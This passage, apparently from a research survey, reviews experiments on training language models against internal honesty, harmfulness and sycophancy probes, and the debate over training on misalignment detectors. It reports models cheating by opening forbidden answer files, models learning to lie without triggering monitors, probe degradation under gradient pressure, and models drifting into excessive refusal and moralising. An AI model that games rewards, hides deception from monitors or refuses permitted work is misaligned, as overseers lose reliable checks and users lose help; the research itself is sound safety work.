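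A rate of 14% is still about one answer in seven, even though the detector was trained on the same kind of conversation. The detector also has to be trained on answers from the model it will label. When it was trained on other models' answers and then labelled those of the 8-billion-parameter model, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers at the strictest settings.

A cheaper version of the method drops the raters and gives every flagged answer a value of −1, even if it is truthful. With detectors that caught at least 90% of lies, this version left only about 10–20% of answers deceptive and undetected, much like the standard one, even though false alarms seem especially harmful here.

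The main results in both studies use scores from the original model's activations. These results show whether training made the model honest, but not whether the original detector would still work on the trained model's activations.

### The same penalty with and without gradients

Fel and colleagues tested the effect on the original probe directly, using the Countdown puzzle in which a forbidden file contains the target number. The prompt also gives an interval whose lowest number is always the target, so the model can learn to find the target without opening the file. The reward is 1 for a solution at the first attempt, 0.9 for one at the second, and 0 for failure.

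For each puzzle, the model produced a group of 32 transcripts. The researchers took each transcript's highest token-level probe score at layer 19 and calculated how many standard deviations it was above the group's average. They subtracted 0.4 times this number from the transcript's reward. If the scores in a group average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, a transcript that scores 5 is two standard deviations above the average, so its reward falls by 0.8. A transcript that scores 0 is half a standard deviation below the average, so its reward rises by 0.2. The penalty shrinks when the rewards within a group are nearly equal.

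Without a penalty, reinforcement learning increased the share of transcripts in which the model cheated by opening the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. A penalty along a random direction did not help, and removing the cheating transcripts from the training data worked in only one of three runs. Every penalty based on a real probe or difference-of-means direction nearly eliminated cheating within about ten updates, and by the end the model solved 96–98% of puzzles honestly.

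The model behaved well whether or not gradients passed through the score, but the original probe stayed more accurate when they did not. Averaged over three runs, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 with gradients through the score, but only to between 0.87 and 0.90 in the other variants. A monitor that falls from 0.98 to 0.87 still needs attention, but the developer may only have to reset its threshold.

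The good behaviour carried over to chess puzzles, which none of the models had trained on. The forbidden file contained the best move. Before any training, the model opened it in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary reinforcement learning on Countdown, it opened the file in 99% of puzzles, compared with at most 0.4% after training with the penalties.

| Training on Countdown | Opened the chess file | Solved chess honestly |
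|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| No penalty | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the model's own activations | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a frozen model's activations | At most 0.4% | 71% |

The frozen model's higher score in the last row may come from a larger model's better representations rather than from the freezing. It was Qwen3.6-35B in this experiment, which is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter model being trained.

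### Harmfulness as the whole reward

In Countdown, the probe only corrected a reward that already specified the task. Fel and colleagues also repeated Libon and colleagues' harmfulness experiment on the same Mistral and Llama models, this time with the internal score as the entire reward, apart from the KL penalty on benign exchanges.

The training signal for each token is the sum of its own harm score and the scores of later tokens, with later ones counting less. If three tokens score 0, 1 and 3 and each step halves the weight, the first token receives 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.25. Training therefore makes a harmless opening such as "Sure, here is" less likely if harmful content follows. In most runs, the score came from a difference-of-means direction between harmful and safe answers, either on the current model, where it was refitted after every update, or on a frozen copy of the model.

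The table shows results on prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoints. The column for safe prompts gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answered. In the DPO runs, a separate judge that reads only the text chose the preferred answers.

| Training | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: safe prompts answered | Mistral: original probe's AUROC | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: safe prompts answered | Llama: original probe's AUROC |
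|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 91% | 0.87 | 0.72 | 89% | 0.87 |
| DPO with a text judge | 0.38 | 91% | 0.86 | 0.52 | 90% | 0.87 |
| Gradients through a refitted probe | 0.21 | 91% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 86% | 0.52 |
| Reward from the current model | 0.01 | 72% | 0.84 | 0.02 | 73% | 0.85 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 | 0.03 | 81% | 0.85 |

The rewards reduced harmfulness more than gradients through the probe did, and the original probe kept nearly all of its accuracy. The table alone does not prove that the gradient caused the difference, because the methods also use different directions and assign credit to tokens differently. Two other comparisons isolate the gradient's effect better.

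Fel and colleagues used the same probe with and without gradients through it. With gradients, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not they refitted the training probe. When they instead used the probe's score as a reward, the AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

In the other, they began with a penalty that affected the model only through its token probabilities, then added a term that passed gradients through the original probe. On Mistral, that probe's AUROC was 0.82 without the added term and 0.67 with it. On Llama, the corresponding values were 0.84 and 0.74. Each harmfulness configuration had only one training run, so small differences between methods may be noise. But the drop after adding gradients is large and appears in both models and in Countdown.

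Wehner and Fritz found a smaller gap with toxicity. After training, the probe used to choose DPO pairs had an AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.942 for the probe used as a penalty in supervised fine-tuning, where gradients passed through the probe. This comparison is weaker because DPO and supervised fine-tuning differ in many other ways.

The choice of direction affected how well the reward worked. Fel and colleagues tested the models on harmful requests for which an attacker had already written the first words of a compliant answer. Rewards from the difference-of-means direction reduced harmfulness to 0.04 on Mistral and 0.02 on Llama, whereas rewards from several fitted probes left it between 0.31 and 0.44. They suggest that a reward should follow the direction along which activations move as an answer becomes more harmful, which may not be the direction that detects harm most accurately.

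### Why a direction can rotate while the probe survives

In the earlier run that used the frozen-copy reward on Mistral, the difference-of-means direction turned by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's AUROC fell only to 0.84. With gradients through the probe, the direction didn't turn much more, by up to 62 degrees on Mistral and 58 degrees on Llama, but the probe was close to useless.

The cosine rule for a pure rotation cannot account for both results. An AUROC of 0.87 corresponds to Φ(1.13). A turn of 50 degrees would multiply the separation by 0.64, giving an AUROC of Φ(0.72), or 0.77, but the probe did better than that. For the runs with gradients, a turn of 62 degrees would give Φ(0.53), or 0.70, and the probe did worse.

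A probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector, w. Let Δ be the average activation of harmful answers minus the average activation of harmless ones. The probe's scores for the two averages differ by w·Δ, so changing Δ by a vector orthogonal to w alters its direction but leaves that difference the same.

Activations have so many dimensions that most changes to them are nearly orthogonal to w. These models' activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector typically has only about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of its length along any given direction. Turning Δ by 50 degrees requires adding a perpendicular vector about 1.2 times as long as Δ. If w initially points along Δ, a random addition of that length would change the probe's separation by only about 2%.

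A gradient through the probe pushes activations along w itself, not in a random direction. Suppose it moves the two averages towards each other along w until they are half as far apart. Δ keeps its direction, but the AUROC falls from 0.87 to Φ(0.56), or 0.71. The angle is therefore an unreliable measure of damage, because it can be large when there is little damage and is zero here despite considerable damage.

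Real changes during training are not random either, but fitting a probe gives some further protection, because a fitted probe puts little weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Fel and colleagues call the fitted probe's weights a filter and the difference-of-means direction a pattern.

For example, suppose each activation vector has two components. Within each class, the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 5. If Δ is (2, 1), the best linear filter divides each component of Δ by that component's within-class variance, which gives w = (2/1, 1/25) = (2, 0.04) and w·Δ = 4.04. Now suppose training changes Δ to (2, 8.4). This turns Δ by 50 degrees but raises w·Δ only to 4.34. If the spread within each class has not changed, the original probe works slightly better than before.

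The same thing apparently happened in Countdown. In the runs without gradients through the probe, a refitted probe's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.75 with the original's (an angle of roughly 41 to 49 degrees), and the original probe remained fairly accurate.

### Refusals and long training runs

The frozen-copy reward preserved the probe better but made the models less useful. The untrained Mistral model failed to answer 9% of the safe prompts in the table, while the version trained with the frozen-copy reward failed to answer 33%. On the safe prompts that Fel and colleagues used to choose checkpoints, the frozen-copy models refused 14–20%, compared with 2–10% for the models trained through the probe. Mistral's higher rate on new prompts suggests that choosing checkpoints this way understated its refusal problem.

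Longer training made this worse, though the harm score and the probe's AUROC didn't show it. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, the frozen-copy models still scored about 0.01 for harmfulness, and the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 (Mistral) and 0.86 (Llama). But the models now responded to harmful requests with long moralising speeches or strings of refusal phrases that ran to the length limit, and they answered only 40% (Mistral) and 58% (Llama) of safe prompts.

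Training through the probe also led to broken text, and it made the probe unreliable. On Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30 after 400 updates, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below harmless ones. The activations had also grown so large that the training procedure ignored many tokens for exceeding a cut-off, which made the measured penalty too low.

Fel and colleagues conclude that a frozen scorer prevents the model from lowering its penalty through its activations, but the model can still lower it by changing its text, so training still needs a limit on KL divergence or length. An honesty reward would need a further check, because an answer that asserts nothing contains no lies. Counting the claims in each answer, as Prasad and colleagues did, is one way to detect whether a model is becoming honest only by saying less.

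## Objectives that keep a concept encoded and readable

When a developer uses a probe's score only as a reward, training no longer pushes the scored activations away from the probe, but the objective also doesn't reward the model for keeping honesty readable. A more direct approach adds a loss term that falls as the chosen property becomes easier for a linear probe to read.

### Auxiliary heads

An auxiliary head is a small predictor that trains together with the model. Dingeto's method, RECAP, attaches linear heads to one layer and minimises

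language-modelling loss + w × head loss

where w sets how much the heads count. If the two losses are 3.2 and 0.5 and w is 0.1, the total is 3.25. The gradient of the head loss changes the head's weights, and it also reaches the layers below, which learn to write the property along directions that the head reads. Moving the property out of the head's reach would raise the loss, so training has no reason to do it.

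Dingeto first tried this on small transformers trained from scratch on template stories. Each story mentions a person, a place and an object before the point where the heads read the activation. Only the person appears again later, so ordinary training does little to make the model retain the place and object. After training with the heads, newly fitted probes read all the chosen details perfectly in all five runs. The heads never decoded details that only appeared later in the story, because they can only make a model keep information it already has.

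The larger test continued training Pythia-160M on 500 million tokens. The heads read layer 6 and predicted which of a set of common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens, and which of those words, if any, was eight tokens back.

| Words to keep readable | Class balancing | Head weight w | Extra language-modelling loss (nats) | New probe's AUROC for presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
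| 8 | No | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | No | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Yes | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

Loss is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and an increase of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. For 64 words with balancing, the 95% interval for the increase in loss over three runs was −0.015 to 0.034 nats, so the true increase could be zero. For 512 words, the model gave correct tokens 13–18% less probability, perhaps because so many words have to share an activation of 768 numbers. The increase for a single honesty property should be closer to that for 64 words than for 512, although Dingeto tested no larger model.

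The targets in RECAP are external, meaning they come from the text and have a definite right answer. Dingeto also tried an objective that instead pulled each activation towards a reconstruction of itself. This removed whatever the reconstruction missed, and new probes were less accurate, although the model predicted text as well as before.

Class balancing deals with rare targets. Suppose a word appears in one window out of 100. A head that ignores the activation and always answers "1%" has an average loss of

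−(0.01 × ln 0.01 + 0.99 × ln 0.99) = 0.056

which is already close to zero, so training has little left to gain from making the word readable. RECAP therefore multiplies the loss on windows that contain the word by the inverse of the word's frequency, here 100. The best constant answer is now about 50%, with a loss of 1.38, and the only way to get much lower is to tell the windows apart. With 64 words and w = 0.1, new probes scored 0.97–0.99 with balancing and 0.79–0.81 without it, which is no better than the model without heads.

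With 512 words and no balancing, the heads reached a low loss, but new probes could read nothing extra. This is one reason Dingeto judges readability only by independent probes, which are fitted after the model is trained, using text it has not seen. A head can also adapt to its model in ways that no other probe shares, so the head's accuracy is weak evidence of readability.

RECAP's effect was limited to the words the heads covered. For the next 64 most common words, a probe that checked claims about which words were present did no better than in the ordinary model (0.66 compared with 0.70). Further training without the heads quickly erodes the effect, but applying the head loss at every tenth step kept the AUROC at 0.85–0.90 after 2,000 steps. Adding readability later is slower than maintaining it. At w = 0.1, the head that predicts the word eight tokens back was still near chance after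 400 steps.

### Heads trained on factual errors

Whether a word appeared recently is a much simpler property than whether a statement is true. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used labels closer to honesty, training heads to flag made-up names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet labeled each name, date or citation by searching the web, and its labels matched a human's in 84% of 50 cases.

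The researchers put a linear head about 95% of the way through the model and trained it together with low-rank adapters in the earlier layers. An error often occupies only part of a phrase, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". Part of the loss therefore depends only on the highest-scoring token in each phrase, pushing its score up if the phrase contains an error and down if it does not.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The third column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's.

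| Training | KL divergence from the original | Answers preferred | MMLU accuracy | Head's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Head and adapters, no KL penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Head and adapters, KL penalty weighted equally with the head loss | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The KL penalty removed almost all of the damage and kept nearly all of the gain. The gain also carried over to data unlike the training set. AUROC rose from 0.856 to 0.896 on medical questions and from 0.845 to 0.885 on mathematics problems, where there are no names or citations to invent.

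These AUROCs come from the head trained with the adapters, so they don't show that an independent probe could read the errors more easily. The training labels also mark whether a claim is true, not whether the model believed it. The heads may not measure anything specific to the model that wrote the text. When Obeso and colleagues ran one model's text through another model's detector, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when they ran each detector on its own model's text, which suggests that the detectors respond mostly to the claims themselves rather than to what the model that wrote them believed.

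The models also became more cautious when trained with the head at the last layer and little regularisation. When asked to name a referee, one model still gave a wrong name but added that it could not confirm it. Obeso and colleagues offer this only as an anecdote, but it suggests that training a model to be readable can change how it behaves, so a developer has to measure both readability and behaviour.

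### Fine-tuning a model to suit a deception probe

The LessWrong post *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* describes a small experiment with deception labels. The "most forbidden technique" is a nickname for training a model on the output of the tools used to inspect it. The usual worry is that such training hides the unwanted property, but the author instead trained Llama 3.1 8B to make deception easier to detect.

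The author started with a linear probe fitted on the role-play data of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which a character has a reason to lie. The author then fine-tuned the model on the same examples with a rank-64 adapter, minimising a weighted sum of the probe's classification loss and a KL penalty. Without the KL penalty, the model quickly stopped producing coherent text.

The classification loss raises the scores of deceptive answers and lowers those of honest answers. In the earlier example of normally distributed scores, moving the averages from +1 and −1 to +1.5 and −1.5 would raise the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.98. A penalty on the model's deceptive answers alone would instead lower their scores towards those of honest answers.

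After fine-tuning, the probe did better on held-out role-play examples. But it did worse on instructed lies and on a set of lies from *How to Catch an AI Liar*, both of which it had previously detected fairly well. It had failed on the insider-trading data even before fine-tuning.

The author suggests two explanations. The training may have strengthened something that merely accompanies deception in the role-play data, or it may have strengthened a real aspect of deception that is rare in the other datasets. The author considers the first five times as likely. The adapter had enough capacity to learn a shortcut, since at rank 64 it trains 524,288 weights for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Reducing the rank to 32 recovered some of the lost generalisation and kept the gain on role-play, but the probe's performance on the other datasets stayed below its original level.

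As a control, one commenter proposed fine-tuning the model towards a random direction instead of the fitted probe. If the random direction then detected role-play deception just as well, the adapter would be adding a new label to the activations rather than strengthening an encoding the model already had.

The hallucination heads generalised much better, perhaps because they were trained on about 25,000 samples of varied text from several models, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. The LessWrong experiment used a single model and evaluated the same probe that had supplied the training loss.

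Some methods improve detection without changing the model's weights. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) learns one vector and adds it to the activations at an intermediate layer. The later layers are nonlinear and can respond differently to truthful and hallucinated answers, so the two may be easier to separate at the final layer, where the detector reads them. They are no easier to separate at the layer where the vector is added, because adding the same vector to every activation leaves the differences between them unchanged. Like a probe, the vector is specific to one version of the model.

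### Holding an existing direction in place

If a probe already works, the developer may only need to stop later training from breaking it. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) does this for refusal. During instruction fine-tuning, it adds a loss term that constrains projections onto the refusal direction, so that the direction drifts less and the model stays safe.

An honesty version could run a stored set of texts through the old and new models and penalise the change in the probe's score:

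average of (w·h_new − w·h_old)²

The earlier probe has weights (2, −1) and constant −1. If fine-tuning moves an activation from (3, 1) to (4, 3), the score stays at 4 and the penalty is zero. If it moves the activation to (3, 2), the score falls to 3 and the penalty is 1. The model can therefore change freely in every direction except the one the probe reads. This penalty would preserve both the alarm threshold and the ranking, and the texts would need no labels.

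No published work appears to have tried this on honesty. If fine-tuning corrects one of the model's false beliefs, the probe's score for a statement of that belief should change, but the penalty would discourage the change. The developer would have to leave such statements out of the stored texts. The penalty also preserves only what the probe could already read, so it would not help detect kinds of lies that the probe misses.

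### Reducing reliance on a concept while leaving it encoded

A developer may want a model to stop acting on a concept but still represent it, so that a probe can check for it. The reliance penalty of Fel and colleagues is meant to achieve this by penalising only how strongly the model's output depends on the concept. They tested it in image experiments and on sycophancy in OLMo 3, an open language model.

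Sycophancy is measured here as how often the model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question after being told that the answer is wrong. This rate rises sharply when OLMo 3 goes through DPO, yet a judge model found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the preference pairs, and more often in the rejected answer than in the preferred one. In most pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model is over ten times as sycophantic. Learning to prefer the larger model's answers may therefore pass its sycophancy on to OLMo 3, even when those answers aren't visibly sycophantic.

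Data with so little visible sycophancy are hard to clean. Removing 30,000 pairs that activated a sycophancy probe lowered the sycophancy rate only slightly. Fel and colleagues instead computed a difference-of-means direction for sycophancy before DPO, then penalised the dependence of the preference margin (d_preferred − d_rejected in the DPO loss) on that direction during DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model still learned nearly everything else that DPO teaches, while its sycophancy stayed near its pre-DPO level. The penalty also worked on 13- and 32-billion-parameter models. The penalty had to use Gradient × Input, because other versions that had worked on images failed here.

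The AUROC of the original sycophancy direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a refitted linear probe separated the two classes perfectly throughout training. This is encouraging because the same penalty, Gradient × Input, had partly erased the background in one of the image models. Part of the concept's encoding moved to a new direction early in training, but this part stayed smaller than the part along the original direction, so the encoding turned by less than 45 degrees in total.

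The drop in the original probe's performance is more serious than it looks. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers would have caught 73% of sycophantic answers before training and 41% afterwards. A developer would have to refit the probe with new labels.

Sycophancy is closely related to dishonesty, but the method can't be applied directly to truth, because a developer wants the model's answers to depend on what it represents as true. Penalizing that reliance would make the model worse. The penalty would have to target something that dishonest answers depend on, such as what the user hopes to hear or whether the user can check the answer. The model would still need its encoding of truth to answer correctly, and no term in the loss would penalize its use.

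### Architecture

The methods so far all add something to the loss, but whether a concept is linearly readable also depends on decisions that developers make before this training, starting with the model's architecture. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect linear encodings. A transformer computes next-token scores by multiplying its final activation by a matrix, and attention also uses matrix multiplication to move information between tokens. If such a step reads a feature from an activation h as w·h, then two contexts that need the same reading must have activations with the same component along w, however different they are otherwise. So the feature has to lie along a direction that does not depend on the context.

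To test this, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the usual linear output with a small neural network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. Some runs happened to learn a more regular representation, and the linear probe succeeded on those too.

The argument applies only to information that the model reads through a linear step. Each transformer layer also has a nonlinear part, and information that only this part uses can take a form that no linear probe can read, such as the product code that appeared when Fel and colleagues kept refitting a projection. The argument also favors linear auxiliary heads, but Dingeto found that a nonlinear head left the chosen words just as readable to a linear probe, though with a larger increase in loss (0.09 nats).

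Models with similar designs can still differ in what a probe can read. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, examined whether a model's activations reveal that it is about to predict the next token badly. The output already shows much of this, because an unsure model spreads its probability over many tokens. Carmichael measured how well a linear probe's score correlates with the model's loss after controlling for the model's confidence and the size of its activations. Across 14 models, these controls removed 60% of the raw correlation on average. A similar check would be useful for honesty probes, since a probe that mostly measures uncertainty would add little to the output probabilities.

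In the Pythia models, which share a training recipe, the remaining correlation was about 0.10 in the three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in the other six. Carmichael treats anything up to 0.15 as no signal. The three weak runs included models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, so size does not explain the gap. The 1-billion and 1.4-billion-parameter models have activation vectors of the same dimension, and both showed the signal early in training. The larger model then lost it while its predictions kept improving.

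The training procedure also affects whether a model keeps the signal. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, number of attention heads and activation length, but only Mistral kept the signal. Carmichael proposes "signal engineering", in which developers choose training procedures partly for which internal signals stay readable.

It is unclear how much of this applies to honesty. Several studies have fitted accurate truth and deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that lost Carmichael's signal, so a model can evidently lose one kind of readable information and keep another. It therefore makes sense for a developer choosing between architectures to fit honesty probes on small trial models, at several checkpoints, before committing to a large training run.

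### Pretraining data

The choice of training text may matter as much as the architecture. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that a model encodes truth because this helps it predict later text. In their experiments, each training sequence resembles two short factual statements, each with a subject and an attribute, and the two attributes are either both right or both wrong.

The size of this benefit is easy to calculate for a model that knows all the facts. If a share ρ of the sequences are true, tracking truth lowers the loss on the second attribute by

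−[ρ ln ρ + (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)]

With equal numbers of true and false sequences, the saving is 0.69 nats. If only 1% are false, it is 0.056 nats, and if none are false, it is zero. In this simple setting, removing all false text from the training data would also remove the reason to encode truth. Real text is messier, and nobody has shown that filtering a real dataset makes truth less readable, but this is worth checking before filtering falsehoods out of pretraining data. Keeping false text grouped by source might preserve the incentive to encode truth.

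### Labels for an honesty head

No published study appears to have trained an auxiliary head on honesty labels and then measured readability with an independent probe. The hallucination heads were trained on labels for factual errors, and the LessWrong experiment used deception labels but no independent probe. Dingeto's method could in principle be applied to honesty, but the heads would need targets, and each obvious choice of target has a flaw.

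| The head learns to predict | How to get the label | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is false | Check it against a source | Flags honest mistakes |
| Whether the prompt asked for a lie | Write the prompt | Flags truthful answers to such prompts |
| Whether the statement contradicts the model's belief | Ask the model the same question neutrally | Misses true statements meant to mislead |
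| Whether the model means to mislead | Judge its written reasoning, or test how it adapts to different listeners | Misses unstated plans, or needs an experiment for each case |

Belief seems the most practical target for a head, as it is for a probe. If a model answers "Canberra" when asked neutrally for the capital of Australia but "Sydney" under pressure, the label for the second answer is "contradicts belief".

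Unlike RECAP's external labels, these labels come from the model itself. If training taught the model to give its false answer to the neutral question too, the label would change to honest and the head would learn the wrong thing. To guard against this, the developer could keep the labels fixed during each round of training, recompute them between rounds, and investigate any belief that changed on a topic the training did not cover.

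*Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) uses the stability of the model's answer as a label, without asking a second question. It slightly disturbs the activation at the end of the model's reasoning, lets the model answer from there, and records whether the answer stays the same. The language model stays frozen while a separate network learns a new representation of the activation in which stable and unstable answers are further apart. Stability probably reflects the model's own confidence better than a fact-check does. But a model could repeat a deliberate lie as consistently as a sincere answer, so stability alone can't serve as an honesty label.

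A target is also no use if the model already makes it readable for another reason. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* found that probes can predict the model's "True" or "False" output under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions, most accurately at around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. A head trained to predict that output would reach a low loss without making honesty any more readable.

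The head could predict the answer the model believes, rather than whether the model is lying, to keep that answer readable. A monitor could then compare it with the text. If the head predicted "Canberra" while the model wrote "Sydney", the monitor would flag the mismatch. Dingeto tested a monitor of this kind, although the claims it checked came from a second model that described the first model's activations. On Pythia-160M, a probe ranked true claims about recent words above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965 after RECAP, compared with 0.823 without it.

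This still requires training data in which the model says something it does not believe. In honest conversations, the answer the model believes is the same as the answer it is about to give, so the head could learn either one. Jayabahu found the same aliasing in truth probes.

### Examples of unprompted deception

Those cases should include more than instructed lies. RECAP had no effect on words outside its list, and fine-tuning for role-play made other kinds of deception harder to detect. In earlier studies, the detector that Hollinsworth and colleagues used missed most spontaneous lies, and the probes that Libon and colleagues fitted on instructed lies did poorly on lies told under pressure. A head trained on instructed lies could make those lies very readable without making the more worrying ones any easier to read.

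The rarity of spontaneous lies makes this harder. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a spontaneous lie, and a judge wrongly labels 1% of honest answers as lies. Then 100,000 answers would include 100 real lies and about 1,000 honest answers labelled as lies. Class balancing gives every answer labelled as a lie a large weight, so the head would mostly learn which features of honest answers lead the judge to mislabel them. The developer would do better with a smaller set of confirmed lies, each checked against the model's neutral answers, than with a large set of automatic labels.

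The test should hold out whole categories of deception, not just individual examples. In the LessWrong experiment, fine-tuning improved the probe's results on held-back examples of role-play but worsened them on other datasets. For example, a developer could train the head on invented statistics and false denials, then test a new probe on concealed conflicts of interest.

### Whether the model uses the readable copy

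Training with an auxiliary head rewards the model for encoding information where the head can read it, whether or not the model uses that information. Dingeto tested this by patching, which means replacing the activation at the head's layer with one from another text. The model's behaviour changed by only about 0.003, so the chosen content had almost no influence on what the model did, even though a probe could read it.

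A monitor can still read a copy of the concept that the model doesn't use, but only the head loss keeps that copy consistent with the model's actual beliefs. In kinds of conversation absent from the head's training data, the copy could keep indicating honesty while the model computes a lie elsewhere. An unused copy is also likely to fade once the heads are removed, as the added readability did in Pythia.

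To test whether a model uses the direction that an honesty head reads, a developer could take a question the model answers truthfully in one context and falsely in another, then copy the component along that direction from the truthful run into the false one. If the model uses the direction, its answer should become more truthful. A change of the same size along a random direction serves as a control. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies a similar question for instructed lies, using sparse autoencoder features to separate what a probe reads from what causes the model's answers.

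Another useful test is to remove the readable direction altogether. If the model can still answer correctly when it is honest, and still tell lies that fit the situation, then it has another encoding of what it believes, and the probe is reading a duplicate. The test is worth repeating at several layers, because later layers sometimes compensate for a change at an earlier one, which can make a single patching result misleading.

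If the model doesn't use the copy, putting more weight on the head loss won't necessarily help, because that only makes the copy easier to read. Training would have to make the model depend on the copy. Concept bottleneck models do this by routing all information through a layer of named concepts, but Dingeto notes that RECAP deliberately doesn't restrict information this way. A full bottleneck would probably reduce a general chatbot's abilities too much. A partial bottleneck, which routes only the decision to assert or deny a claim through the readable direction, might preserve enough ability, but it would first require a way to locate that decision in the model.

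## The argument for keeping probes out of training

An auxiliary head, a refitted probe and a probe-based reward all let a measurement of the model influence its training. Some researchers think developers should never allow this. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes a model's output, the method that produces it, and the technique researchers use to analyse that method. Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on the output, because developers need the analysis to detect misbehaviour, and training on the results of that analysis teaches the model to defeat it.

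Mowshowitz wrote mainly about chains of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI had found that when it penalised a model for writing plans to cheat in its chain of thought, the model eventually cheated without mentioning it there. People disagree about whether the same rule should apply to activations. In February 2026, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, defended research on training with activations. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes Nanda's main arguments and an objection by Bronson Schoen, then discusses which measurements developers should train on and which they should keep for testing.

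### What an untouched test is worth

An audit is most informative if the developer has not trained the model to pass it. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) imagines a developer with many ideas for training a model, 10% of which produce an aligned model, one with the goals its developer intended. In this example, 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

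If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss, and a misaligned model can pass after a small change in its weights, almost every model will pass. The chance that a passing model is aligned then probably stays near 10%. MacDermott compares this to offering a million pounds to a French speaker and testing candidates by asking them to translate one sentence. A passer-by who translates it without warning probably speaks French, but someone who first saw the sentence on a poster may have just looked it up.

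Keeping the test out of training is expensive. Only 18 of the 100 models pass, so the developer needs 5.6 training runs on average to get one that does. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, considers runs that cost $10 billion each, so the average total would be about $56 billion.

The 50% figure also depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently. At the opposite extreme, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do. A developer who keeps training new models until one passes will then end up with an aligned model only 10% of the time. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%, but the chance falls to 10% for a pass after one failure and about 1% for a pass after two. Real ideas probably lie somewhere between these extremes, so a failed audit should make the developer doubt the whole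 approach, not just the model that failed.

The reply to MacDermott argues that training on a test can still be the better choice, using Bayes' rule in the form

odds after passing = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model that passes the test is aligned are 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, a probability of 50%. Training on the test may let every model pass, which reduces the last factor to 1 and makes the test worthless. But if the same training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the odds would still rise from 1 to 1.5. Such a gain is most plausible early in training, when a model may not yet be able to fake a pass and its values may still be easy to change.

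The developer can no longer use the test to show that the share actually rose, and so needs a separate measure. Libon and colleagues used MASK, which doesn't rely on the training probe. Their gains on it are evidence that training against a probe can make a model more honest, at least where honesty can be checked with a benchmark.

Nanda also questions whether there is a test worth protecting. In an exchange quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Nanda argued that researchers hadn't yet shown internals to be useful for anything important except misuse probes, and did not trust any existing lie detector. The detector that Hollinsworth and colleagues used missed most spontaneous lies, which supports this caution. MacDermott accepts that a weak test adds little. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a pass raises the chance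 that a model is aligned to only about 2%.

But developers hope to have better probes later, and damage to the encoding today could make those probes less effective, even if today's probes are poor.

### Honesty or hiding

The central worry is that a model can avoid a penalty on detected lies by learning to lie undetected rather than by becoming honest. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes a 2022 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky that training against a detector means "partially optimizing for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". According to Mowshowitz, models tend to stop misbehaving under a little training pressure, because this is the easier way to avoid the penalty, but under a lot more they tend to learn to misbehave without setting off the monitor. A short experiment could therefore look like a success even if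 a longer one would fail.

Nanda replies that all training rewards a stand-in for what developers want. Human ratings, for example, reward answers that look good to the rater. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to accept training on behaviour but reject training on activations, and thinks that whether to train on activations depends on facts researchers have yet to establish. Activations might also help specify things that are hard to judge from an answer, such as whether the model acted for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching.

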